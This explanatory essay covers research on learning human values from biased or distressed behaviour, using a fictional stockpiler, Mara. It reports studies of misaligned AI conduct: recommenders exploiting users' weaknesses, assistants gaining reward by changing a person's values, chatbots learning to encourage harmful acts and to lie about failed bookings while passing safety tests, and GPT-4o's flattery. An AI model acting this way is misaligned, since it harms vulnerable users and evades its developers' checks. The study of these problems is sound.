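No model of human choice will be exact, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question.

The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. However closely the model must match a person's real behaviour, there could still be a person whose values the learner would get badly wrong. To prove this, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person whose bias affects exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe. They think this is unlikely in practice, and it is hard to see why anyone's fear would follow such a pattern.

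The encouraging result puts a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the person

The model error is a standard measure of the distance between predicted and actual behaviour, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c reflects how quickly the observed behaviour becomes less likely as the assumed reward moves away from the best fit. Halving the model error halves the limit.

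The result requires a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, then increasing chocolate's reward further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues show that this condition can fail even in a simple navigation task.

They also tested the idea on 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play would infer the wrong landing spot. As the researchers made the learner's model of the players more realistic, it inferred the pad's position more accurately.

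Mara's case fits this pattern when her fear is rare. If she were afraid in only 5% of weeks, the inferred advantage of the visit would be about 0.85 instead of 1. If she were always afraid, a model with her stipulated values would predict visits in 73% of weeks, but she would make them in only 12%. The model error would then be large, and because the limit on mistakes about her values grows with the model error, those mistakes could be large too. Designers also can't measure the model error from her choices alone, because they would need to know her real values to work out what the model should have predicted.

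### When does a wrong target become a catastrophe?

A somewhat wrong target might still be good enough. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study when it isn't. They call a target catastrophic if an agent pursuing it with ever greater power would push what people really value down to its lowest possible level.

Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. An agent that agreed exactly on the first three but valued the crash at 1 would pass any test that allows one disagreement in four, and would then crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that when the number of outcomes is finite and people regard none of them as perfect, only a test that allows no disagreement can rule out a catastrophic target. When outcomes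 vary continuously, no test that allows any disagreement can rule one out, however strict.

These results show that catastrophic targets exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues describe the target in their continuous proof as not particularly natural. Stress also seems unlikely to cause such an error, since frightened people don't usually want trains to crash.

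Their third result, which is closer to Mara's situation, concerns an agent that cares about everything people care about but trades those things off at the wrong rate. An example is a restaurant manager who values both meals served and happy customers but ends up serving huge numbers of terrible meals. An outcome is efficient if nobody can get more of one thing without giving up some of another. The wrong trade-off can lead the agent to the worst efficient outcome, but not to anything worse.

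Every way of dividing Mara's 52 weeks between food and visits is efficient. The worst is 52 batches of food, worth 52 by her calm values, compared with 104 for a year of visits. The assistant could leave her with half the value she might have had, which is bad but not catastrophic. But if food were worth almost nothing to her after the first four batches, a year of food would be worth only a little over 4. So the damage from a distorted trade-off depends on how bad the extremes are, as well as on how far the learner's values are from hers.

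The strength of the training matters too. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(strength × score), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the example with three answers, food scored about 0.31 higher than the visit. If a chat assistant started out equally likely to recommend either, training at a strength of 1 would make it about 1.4 times as likely to recommend food as the visit, and training at a strength of 10 would make it about 20 times as likely.

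### When irrational choices are informative

A perfectly calm and rational person isn't always the best one to learn from. A perfectly rational Mara would choose the visit every week whether its advantage was 0.1 or 10, so her choices would not show how much she cared about it. A less consistent Mara chooses the visit more often when it matters more to her, so the 73% is some evidence of how large the advantage is.

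Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that noisy choices can reveal everything about a person's values in cases where rational choices reveal nothing. They also simulated people with biases such as shortsightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, and gave the learner the correct model of each bias. At the right strength, all but one type of bias made the person's values easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

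In one simulation, a driver merged into traffic, and the learner had to work out which of four sets of priorities the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever the priorities, so the learner found out almost nothing about them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would sometimes swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. From that behaviour, the learner gained about half of the available information about the driver's priorities.

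The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, which changes how strongly a person feels gains and losses. This is probably the simulated bias most like a fear that makes stored food seem more valuable, so the encouraging result may not extend to Mara.

The benefit also depends on the learner having a good model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their choices. Often, however, the learner only needed to assume the right type of bias and could be wrong about its strength.

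The same is true of Mara when she is afraid in half of the weeks. If the learner's model of fear correctly adds 3 to the value of food in those weeks, the learner recovers the visit's correct advantage of 1. If the model adds only 1, the learner infers an advantage of about 0.18, which is far too small but still puts the visit first.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give another reason for optimism. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may be having a heart attack. If the diagnosis is certain, every sensible doctor makes the same choice, so an observer can't learn from it how the doctor weighs a missed heart attack against unnecessary treatment. Choices made when the diagnosis is uncertain do reveal this. Under some assumptions, a learner can recover the doctor's weighting exactly, even if the doctor ignores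 part of the patient's record, provided the doctor makes the best use of the rest. Exhaustion might narrow a doctor's attention in this way without changing their values, but it could also make their decisions erratic, and then they would no longer be making the best use of what they notice.

Permanent fear is harder to correct for. Fear adds 3 to the value of Mara's food. A learner that subtracts the full 3 corrects the other option's inferred advantage over food from −2 to 1, but one that subtracts only 1 gets −1 and still ranks food first. A theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann implies that no amount of her behaviour could show which correction is right without some other assumption about her.

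## Can a learning system tell a distortion from a preference?

Mara's purchases depend on two things that nobody can observe directly: what she wants, and how she turns her wants into decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call a person's wants the reward function and their way of pursuing them the planner. The planner contains a person's reasoning, but also their biases and limitations. Together, the two produce a policy, which is a complete account of what the person would do in every situation:

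planner(reward function) = policy

A learning system observes all or part of the policy and has to infer the reward function from it. This is like finding a number when you know only its product with another unknown number.

### Two explanations for the same rice

In the earlier example, permanent fear raised the value Mara put on a batch of stored food from 1 to 4, while a visit to her sister stayed at 2. Suppose the extra 3 is the food's value as insurance, which is the chance of another shortage multiplied by how much the food would matter to her if one came. Suppose the true chance is 2%.

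| | She values a full larder | She overestimates the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shortage, as she sees it | 2% | 30% |
| Value of the food in a shortage | 150 | 10 |
| Value as insurance | 3 | 3 |
| Total value when she chooses | 4 | 4 |
| Weeks in which she visits her sister | 12% | 12% |
| Total value if she knew the true chance | 4 | 1.2 |

Mara's receipts are the same in both cases, but she needs different help in each. If she has the odds right and values a full larder this much, the assistant should keep buying rice. If she overestimates the risk, accurate odds would cut the food's value to 1.2, and she would rather have the train ticket.

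Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the choice is far wider than this, because any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. A planner could ignore the reward function and always produce exactly what Mara does. What she does with rice would then be consistent with any desire, even a desire to sail round the world.

More observation can't help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows her whole policy. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are easier to resolve. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that when environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, what a system learns in them carries over to new ones. But observing an irrational person in more environments doesn't necessarily let the system separate what they want from their mistakes.

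### Why the simplest explanation can be absurd

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learning system can't tell a distortion from a preference just by choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, which is how scientists usually choose between explanations. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Anyone with a planner and a reward function can work out the policy by running one on the other, which takes very little extra code. So no explanation of Mara can be much shorter than a bare description of what she does.
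2. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that description. In one, she wants nothing and simply behaves this way. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and succeeds perfectly. In a third, she wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it.
3. A sensible explanation has to include where she goes wrong and by how much, which takes extra information. It is therefore longer, and a preference for simplicity counts against it.

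The proof of the first two steps holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The last step is a conjecture, supported by examples such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. A full account of anchoring would have to state how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Reversing both Mara's wants and her way of pursuing them in the correct explanation gives another explanation of the same behavior. It is about as simple as the correct one, so a learning system can't even use simplicity to tell whether she wants to see her sister or avoid her.

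Designers reject the sailing theory because of what they already believe about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. These assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and a system can't get them from observation alone. Cases like the table, where both explanations are ordinary, are harder.

### What can break the tie

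People constantly make normative assumptions about each other. In Gorman and Armstrong's example, we assume that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at us is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. In Mara's case, a designer might assume that acting on badly wrong odds is an error but caring a great deal about food is not. That assumption settles what the assistant should correct, but the assistant still has to find out which odds she believes.

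It could ask her to estimate the chance of a shortage, much as players in the trading experiment had to guess the next price. An answer of 30% would favour the second explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show why beliefs matter so much. Alice has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want Bob's money and think, from the odds, that she is winning. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. She makes the same call in both cases, though her goals are opposites. Watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards would help, although interpreting a human Alice's behaviour in this way already takes many assumptions.

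Mara's own statements are evidence too. She might say that she knows the stockpile is silly but can't stop. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a similar case, a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A system that only counted the cigarettes smoked would predict this person's behavior well but misunderstand what they value. However, an assistant that relies on statements has to assume that people are sincere and know themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and other research on how people fail to see their own biases.

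The fourth source of evidence is comparison over time. If Mara's fear came in spells, and the assistant knew when they occurred, it could compare her calm and fearful weeks to work out how much her fear raises the value she places on the food.

Even this comparison doesn't show which Mara to believe. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person whose behaviour changes when an AI manipulates them, for instance with propaganda or drugs. The person may stay rational and want different things in each condition, or their wants may stay the same while the manipulation overrides them. Both explanations fit the behaviour, and the same is true if fear replaces the manipulation. For a short panic, though, a modest assumption is enough, because Mara will usually disown the panic buying once she is calm.

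Observing people over time also helps when they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who acts poorly at first and improves with experience. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring that person's goals and shows that in other cases guarantees are impossible. If a person improves, an AI has some reason to trust their later choices more than their early ones, and the same would be true if their choices were distorted by a fear that wore off.

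### When the fear doesn't wear off

When a preference forms under stress, there is no later calm period to compare it with. Mara's records from before the shortage would show that she has changed, but that would be true whether the shortage distorted her choices or gave her a new preference.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about biases that never fade in *From Observation to Intervention*. Suppose one grocer delivers on time in 90% of weeks and another in 80%, but Mara remembers half of the on-time deliveries as late. Her experience is then the same as that of a woman with a perfect memory whose grocers deliver on time in 45% and 40% of weeks. If the two women start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, they will switch between grocers in the same pattern. An observer who sees only their choices can only guess which woman has the bad memory, however long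 the observer watches.

The result holds only if the observer doesn't know how often the grocers deliver. Delivery records should be enough to tell the women apart, but good records are much easier to get for groceries than for famines, which are rare.

Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can sometimes learn more by intervening. Their example is confirmation bias, which makes people discount evidence against what they already expect. The observer makes a person's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased one explains the failures away and carries on. If the person was confident to begin with, the test can be as accurate as the observer likes, given enough failures. It would be useless for the two women and their grocers, though, because both women remember failures correctly.

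Mara has already been through something like this test in reverse. The shops have been full since the shortage ended, and she still stockpiles, so she probably doesn't quickly revise a high estimate of the risk. But a stubborn belief and a lasting value would both keep her stockpiling however long the shops stayed full, so we can't tell from her persistence which one she has.

### Teaching a system about biases

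Designers can try writing assumptions about human error into a system that needs them. Evans and colleagues did this in 2015 for two kinds of error, false beliefs and giving in to temptation. Their program inferred an imaginary person's preferences, beliefs and weaknesses together from the person's walk to a place to eat.

In one case, the walker took a long route to a vegetarian café. They might have been avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or they might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The route is evidence that they like noodles only if they believed the noodle shop was open. Similarly, how much Mara's rice reveals about her values depends on how likely she thinks a shortage is.

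In another test, the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program still gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, because it allowed for temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% agreed. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is hard to distinguish from an even split. The walker was fictional, so there was no true preference to check against. The experiment measured whether the program made the same assumptions as human judges, which is useful but doesn't show that those assumptions are right.

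Specifying every human bias by hand looks hopeless, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from data. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they could not do this without assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the system already knows the person's goals in some of the tasks.

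Researchers tested the idea on 12 types of simulated people moving around a grid, including some who were shortsighted, some who were overconfident and some who only made random errors. A system that planned with the goals it inferred earned, on average, the following share of the best possible reward.

| What the system assumed | Share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67% |
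| People are rational apart from noise | 80% |
| It can learn the bias, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| It can learn the bias from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| It can learn the bias with neither kind of help | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. The system had the same 8,000 demonstrations, but they were almost useless without a starting assumption about rationality.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless called their findings mixed, because the neural network that learned the biases planned less accurately than an exact planning model. For a simulated person who chose perfectly, the exact model earned 98% of the possible reward and the network about 87%. But the exact model earned only 9% when the person's choices were noisy. These results all come from simulations, none of which modeled a person who had lived through a famine.

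In Mara's case, the more interesting kind of help is telling the assistant her goals in a few tasks. If she says she wants the cheapest phone contract and then picks an expensive one with a long guarantee, the assistant learns something about how she handles risk. But Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different areas of life. Someone may be terrified of running out of food but relaxed about phones.

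### Can a language model supply the missing assumptions?

Language models have read an enormous amount of what people write about each other's motives and mistakes, so they might provide the assumptions that designers can't list. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, put a version of this idea into practice. For each comparison in the training data, a language model estimates the probability, D, that a cognitive bias affected the rater's choice. The method then sets the sensitivity β in the Boltzmann model separately for each comparison:

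β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

θ is the threshold for treating a choice as suspect, and k controls how sharply β falls once D passes θ. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98. One with a 90% chance gets 0.02, so it has almost no effect on training.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger well-known errors such as the gambler's fallacy. In their default setup, three-quarters of the training labels favoured the biased answer. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

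This is encouraging for panic buying. If the language model could spot Mara's fearful weeks, the system would learn mostly from the calm ones and recover something close to the right values. The method would help less if her fear were permanent, because it can reduce the weight of a suspect choice but can't work out what she would have chosen instead. If all of Mara's food purchases are suspect, ignoring them leaves the system very little to learn from.

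The test questions also had correct answers, unlike Mara's budget. Even with those answers available, the language model sometimes got the direction of a bias backwards, and Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to fix this. Somebody could label examples of hoarding too, but they would have to make the judgement about Mara that the system was supposed to make.

A language model may have learned that people often hoard after a famine, but both explanations in the first table predict that. It would help to know how often such people misjudge the risk and how often they simply care more about food, but there is too little research on the lasting effects of hardship to give a reliable figure. People also disagree about what is irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite differences between cultures, between people in the same culture, and within one person on different occasions.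 So a language model can supply an assumption, often a sensible one, but it may not be right for Mara.

### Knowing someone's weak points

A system that corrects for Mara's fear has to know what frightens her, when, and how strongly she reacts. The same information could help someone use that fear to sell her rice.

Gorman and Armstrong explore this danger with a simulated video recommender. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos and tries to get a user to watch to the end. Five features of each video concern what the user enjoys, such as the story, and five concern tricks that hold the user's attention, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes the video is

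exp(−a − b)

where a measures how far the video is from the user's tastes and b how far its tricks are from the ones that work on that user. The user gains 10 − 100a from watching, compared with 0 for doing something else, so the tricks add nothing of value.

Suppose one video has a = 0.05 and b = 0.6. The user has a 52% chance of finishing it and gains 5. Another has a = 0.15 and b = 0.1. The user has a 78% chance of finishing it but loses 5. The recommender picks the second video.

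In the simulation, a recommender that knew everything about its users got them to finish 77% of its videos but left them worse off, with an average score of about −2.4. When a system always chose the video closest to the user's tastes, users finished 46% and scored about +3 on average. Recommenders that started with less information also left their users worse off. The one that knew only people's tastes did the least harm at first, then did more as it learned which tricks worked. The one that knew only their irrationalities exploited them as much as it could at first, then improved as it learned their tastes.

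Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that it should learn values directly rather than infer them from biases and behaviour. The simulation supports the first point only early on, because all the recommenders that tried to maximise viewing drifted towards the same −2.4. Their initial knowledge affected how soon they did harm, but the goal of maximising viewing caused it. Learning values directly is also difficult because it requires normative assumptions, as Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge.

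Even a system that aims to serve people can misuse what it knows. Suppose an assistant can score 100 by serving Mara's calm priorities, and it assigns a 5% chance that whatever she ends up pursuing is what she truly values. If it could make her obsessed with something very easy to supply, it might score 3,000 on that goal and 0 on her calm priorities. The expected score would be 0.05 × 3,000 = 150, so changing Mara would score higher than helping her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this problem and add that the system has a further reason to take over when a person is irrational, because taking over lets it make the person's choices more rational.

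### Who gets corrected

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether the "true" values that correction is supposed to recover correspond to anything real. They worry that correcting feedback might remove valuable information, and that the people in charge of it could abuse their position to discard inconvenient feedback.

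In Horter and colleagues' formula, a choice with a 40% chance of bias gets a β of 0.73 when the threshold θ is 0.5, but only 0.12 when θ is 0.2. They set θ to the value that best separated biased answers from correct ones. Questions without a correct answer don't allow that check, so a company could set θ wherever it liked and remove most of a complaint's influence without deleting it.

Their method also evaluates a person's choice rather than their situation. This makes sense for logic puzzles, because a rater who avoids the trap keeps full weight. On questions of value, however, it could discount people because of what they conclude. Suppose tenants who fear eviction keep marking down a housing chatbot that tells them to trust their landlord. A developer could call these ratings distorted by fear, but the tenants may know more about the landlord than the developer does.

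## Do systems trained on human feedback pick up impaired-state preferences?

Mara's assistant is fictional, and most of the learners discussed so far have been equations or simulations. Real systems already learn from people in many states of mind, so researchers can check what those systems pick up. But three things can go wrong, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

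If the assistant learns from Mara's purchases and infers that she wants rice more than she does when calm, it has learned a distorted preference. If it also learns from her ratings, and she gives it a thumbs up whenever it tells her that another sack is a wise precaution, it may start telling her this every time she seems frightened. It has then learned to please a frightened person. If these messages leave her more afraid, it has also worsened her state.

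An assistant could do any one of these without the others. To show that a system learned a distortion, researchers need to compare systems trained on people in different states. To show that it made people worse, they need to compare people who used it with similar people who didn't.

### Where a person's state gets in

Language models first learn from a huge amount of text, some of it written by people who were frightened, drunk or grieving. But a model that can continue a panicked forum post in a panicked style hasn't necessarily acquired panicky goals, since it can continue a calm post calmly too. A model's habits are also hard to trace back to this text. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) considered it unclear how much of language models' sycophancy, their tendency to flatter and agree with users,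 came from the text and how much from later training on feedback. The effects of writers' fear or exhaustion would probably be even harder to trace.

Developers pay people to compare a model's answers, and some also use ratings from users, usually a thumbs up or thumbs down. Recommender systems, which choose the posts or films people see, rely heavily on engagement data such as clicks and viewing time. People produce this data without stopping to think, so a temporary state such as stress seems especially likely to affect it.

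### Choices made in a hurry

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a recommender learns more bias from hurried choices than from careful ones. Participants chose four films from a set of 42, knowing that they would get a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a real review and the name of the person recommending it. The researchers chose names that signalled race and gender and assigned them at random, so the names carried no information about the films.

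Some participants had five minutes to choose, were told that this wasn't much time, and saw an on-screen clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, were told that this was plenty, and saw a clock that counted in minutes.

In the first experiment, with 981 people, unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, a gap small enough to be chance. The gap was 3.1 points among rushed participants. Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on rushed choices and another on unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same people, whose choices had not been used to train either algorithm. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations an average of 2.7 places above the rest, compared with about one place for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

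The second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. Own-group favouritism was not statistically significant in either condition, and was slightly smaller among rushed participants (0.5 points) than unhurried ones (0.8 points). But the algorithms still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 places after training on rushed choices and 1.9 after training on unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many choices, so it can pick up a bias too small to detect in the raw clicks. That could explain why the algorithms were biased at all, but not why the rushed data produced more bias when the rushed men showed slightly less.

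Ranking can also turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose an algorithm can distinguish the 42 films only by whether they come from a viewer's own group, as 21 of them do. If it predicts that the viewer will click on own-group films 19% of the time and on the others 18% of the time, it will put all 21 own-group films first. Their average position will be 11th and that of the others will be 32nd, a gap of 21 places from a difference of one percentage point.

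The first experiment is good evidence that a system can learn a distorted preference from people in a particular state, because participants were randomly assigned to be rushed. But the experiment tested haste and didn't measure stress. Agan and colleagues expect stress to make choices more automatic too, and a few participants mentioned that the clock made them anxious. Having five minutes to pick a film is also very different from living through two years of food shortage.

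### Two Facebook algorithms

Agan and colleagues also audited two of Facebook's existing algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people react to quickly as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends, and a survey of 300 users found that people tend to consider these suggestions more carefully.

In the US, 662 users shared their screens with researchers and rated the friends' posts among the first 60 items in their feed, from 1 (could skip) to 7 (definitely wanted to see). Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those from people of their own race 1.19 places higher on average. The researchers detected no bias in People You May Know among the 436 users whose recommendations they checked. Results were much the same in a smaller audit of 200 people in India, which looked at religion instead of race.

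Users' ratings of posts barely favoured their own race, so News Feed seems to have learned something they wouldn't ask for. However, outsiders can't see what data Facebook's algorithms use, and News Feed and the friend-suggestion algorithm differ in many ways besides how quickly people make the choices. Users also rated how familiar a suggested friend was, instead of how much they wanted to add them, so the two comparisons use slightly different standards. The audit fits the idea that hurried behaviour teaches systems a distorted preference, but only the laboratory experiment isolates the effect of hurrying.

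The same distortion in people's choices can bias a system in different directions, depending on what the system learns to predict. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) illustrates this with police searches. An algorithm that learns to predict whom officers will search inherits their prejudice. But if it learns to predict which searches will find something illegal, and its data covers only the people officers chose to search, the bias can reverse. Prejudiced officers search one group on weaker suspicion, so more of those searches find nothing, and the group looks more innocent in the data than it would if officers had been fair.

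The same could happen with Mara. An assistant that learns to predict what she buys will learn the preferences her fear produces. If it instead learns to predict whether she eats what she buys, its data may show much of her rice going stale, and it may undervalue even a sensible supply. So a designer who knows that the data come from frightened people still needs to know what the system is predicting before guessing which way it will err.

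### Tired raters

The film experiment's participants were also in a fairly similar position to paid raters. They were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies, and their choices under time pressure became training data. But they were choosing films for themselves, while a rater for a chat assistant compares two answers to someone else's question, usually with guidelines, so haste may affect the rater's choices differently.

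Rater fatigue could plausibly distort what a system learns. Suppose a long answer and a short one are equally good, and alert raters split evenly between them. Tired raters skim both and always pick the long one because it looks more thorough. If tired raters make 20% of the comparisons, the long answer wins 60% of the time, and the usual formula for converting comparisons into reward scores gives it an advantage of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The assistant would then learn to write long answers even though raters don't favor them when alert.

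That is only a supposition. To test it properly, researchers would randomly assign raters to short or long shifts, compare their labels, and then compare the models trained on those labels. A similar experiment could vary raters' mood or the amount of distressing material they read. Evidence of low pay or gruelling shifts would be a good reason to treat raters better, but it wouldn't show that their labels had changed, let alone that a model had learned from the change.

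Paid raters are a safer source of feedback than users in one respect. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. It can learn what appeals to raters in general, but it can't adapt to one rater's bad day. A user, however, may tell a chatbot in the first message that she hasn't slept for three nights, which gives the model information it could adapt to.

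### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal sometimes favoured agreeable answers, and that the update's combined changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

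OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before the release, and its other tests mostly looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it largely because of the users' reaction. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, concluded that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

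In this case, a deployed system learned to please people, probably in part from their ratings. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the ratings were only one of several changes. Others affected how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. The account also doesn't separate ratings from distressed users from anyone else's. Calm people enjoy flattery too, so the episode doesn't show that distressed people's ratings taught the model to flatter.

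An essay on jasmi.news argues that the conflict was partly between what people say they want from AI and the answers they reward with a thumbs up. Someone can enjoy hearing that his business plan is brilliant and still wish for an assistant that would tell him when it isn't. That wish is a meta-preference, which a thumbs up doesn't record. The essay blames commercial incentives more than any technical difficulty, since OpenAI could make the model less sycophantic and eventually did.

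### When only a few users are susceptible

People in acute distress are a small share of ChatGPT's users. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 800 million weekly users for the same month. With 800 million users, those shares would be about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.2 million in each of the other groups, though some people may belong to more than one.

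These groups include many people but produce a tiny fraction of the data. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01% of messages. If developers simply averaged everyone's ratings, these groups would barely affect the result. The estimates leave out people who are merely tired, worried or short of money, who must be far more common. They also leave out anyone whose distress doesn't show in what they type.

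However, a chatbot that can recognise vulnerable users can answer them differently. Williams and colleagues tested this possibility by training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement. The researchers gave these few a background suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

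Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them to do harmful things while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the background didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, so the chatbot could learn from other cues.

A simple calculation shows why 2% is enough. Suppose encouragement scores 1 with a susceptible user and −1 with anyone else, while sound advice scores the reverse. A chatbot that treats everyone alike does best by always giving sound advice, which scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average. A chatbot that can tell users apart scores 1 every time. If susceptible users were rarer, the chatbot would have fewer chances to learn, but it would still score more by encouraging them. The harm here falls almost entirely on the minority, whereas in the earlier water barrel example a frightened minority changed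 the answer everyone got.

This also makes the problem hard to spot. After training with users, 2% of whom were susceptible, the chatbot scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could falsely reassure a developer.

Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking setting, the chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. With the filter, it stopped lying but started talking users out of booking. When the researchers had a chatbot from the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

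The experiment shows that training can teach a system to please vulnerable people in ways that harm them. It doesn't show that any company's chatbot has learned to do so, because the researchers invented the users and decided what they would reward. The chatbot in the experiment only had to learn what earned a thumbs up from these users, and it could do that without learning a distorted account of what they wanted from life.

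Developers can also change how a model treats distressed people without relying on those people's ratings. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. On prompts related to psychosis, the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. These are OpenAI's own figures. Experts who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller fall in undesired responses, of 39 to 52%, according to The Star.

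### What people rate highly

The largest relevant study of real conversations comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to sort 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so researchers didn't have to read people's chats. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. They call this disempowerment potential. Examples include telling a user that strangers really are following him, or writing every message that someone sends to her boyfriend.

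Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

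The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often disempowerment potential appeared. This doesn't show that Claude treated vulnerable people differently, because their conversations may have differed too. A chatbot has an opportunity to confirm a delusion when a man believes his colleagues are plotting against him, but not when someone is fixing a spreadsheet.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Ratings were also above average when a user had apparently come to believe something false. They were well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't really theirs, because users often expressed regret in these conversations.

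So a thumbs down seems useful as a warning only when the person notices that something has gone wrong. The man who believes there is a plot against him is probably grateful that Claude agreed. Mara might be grateful too if her assistant confirmed that another famine was coming.

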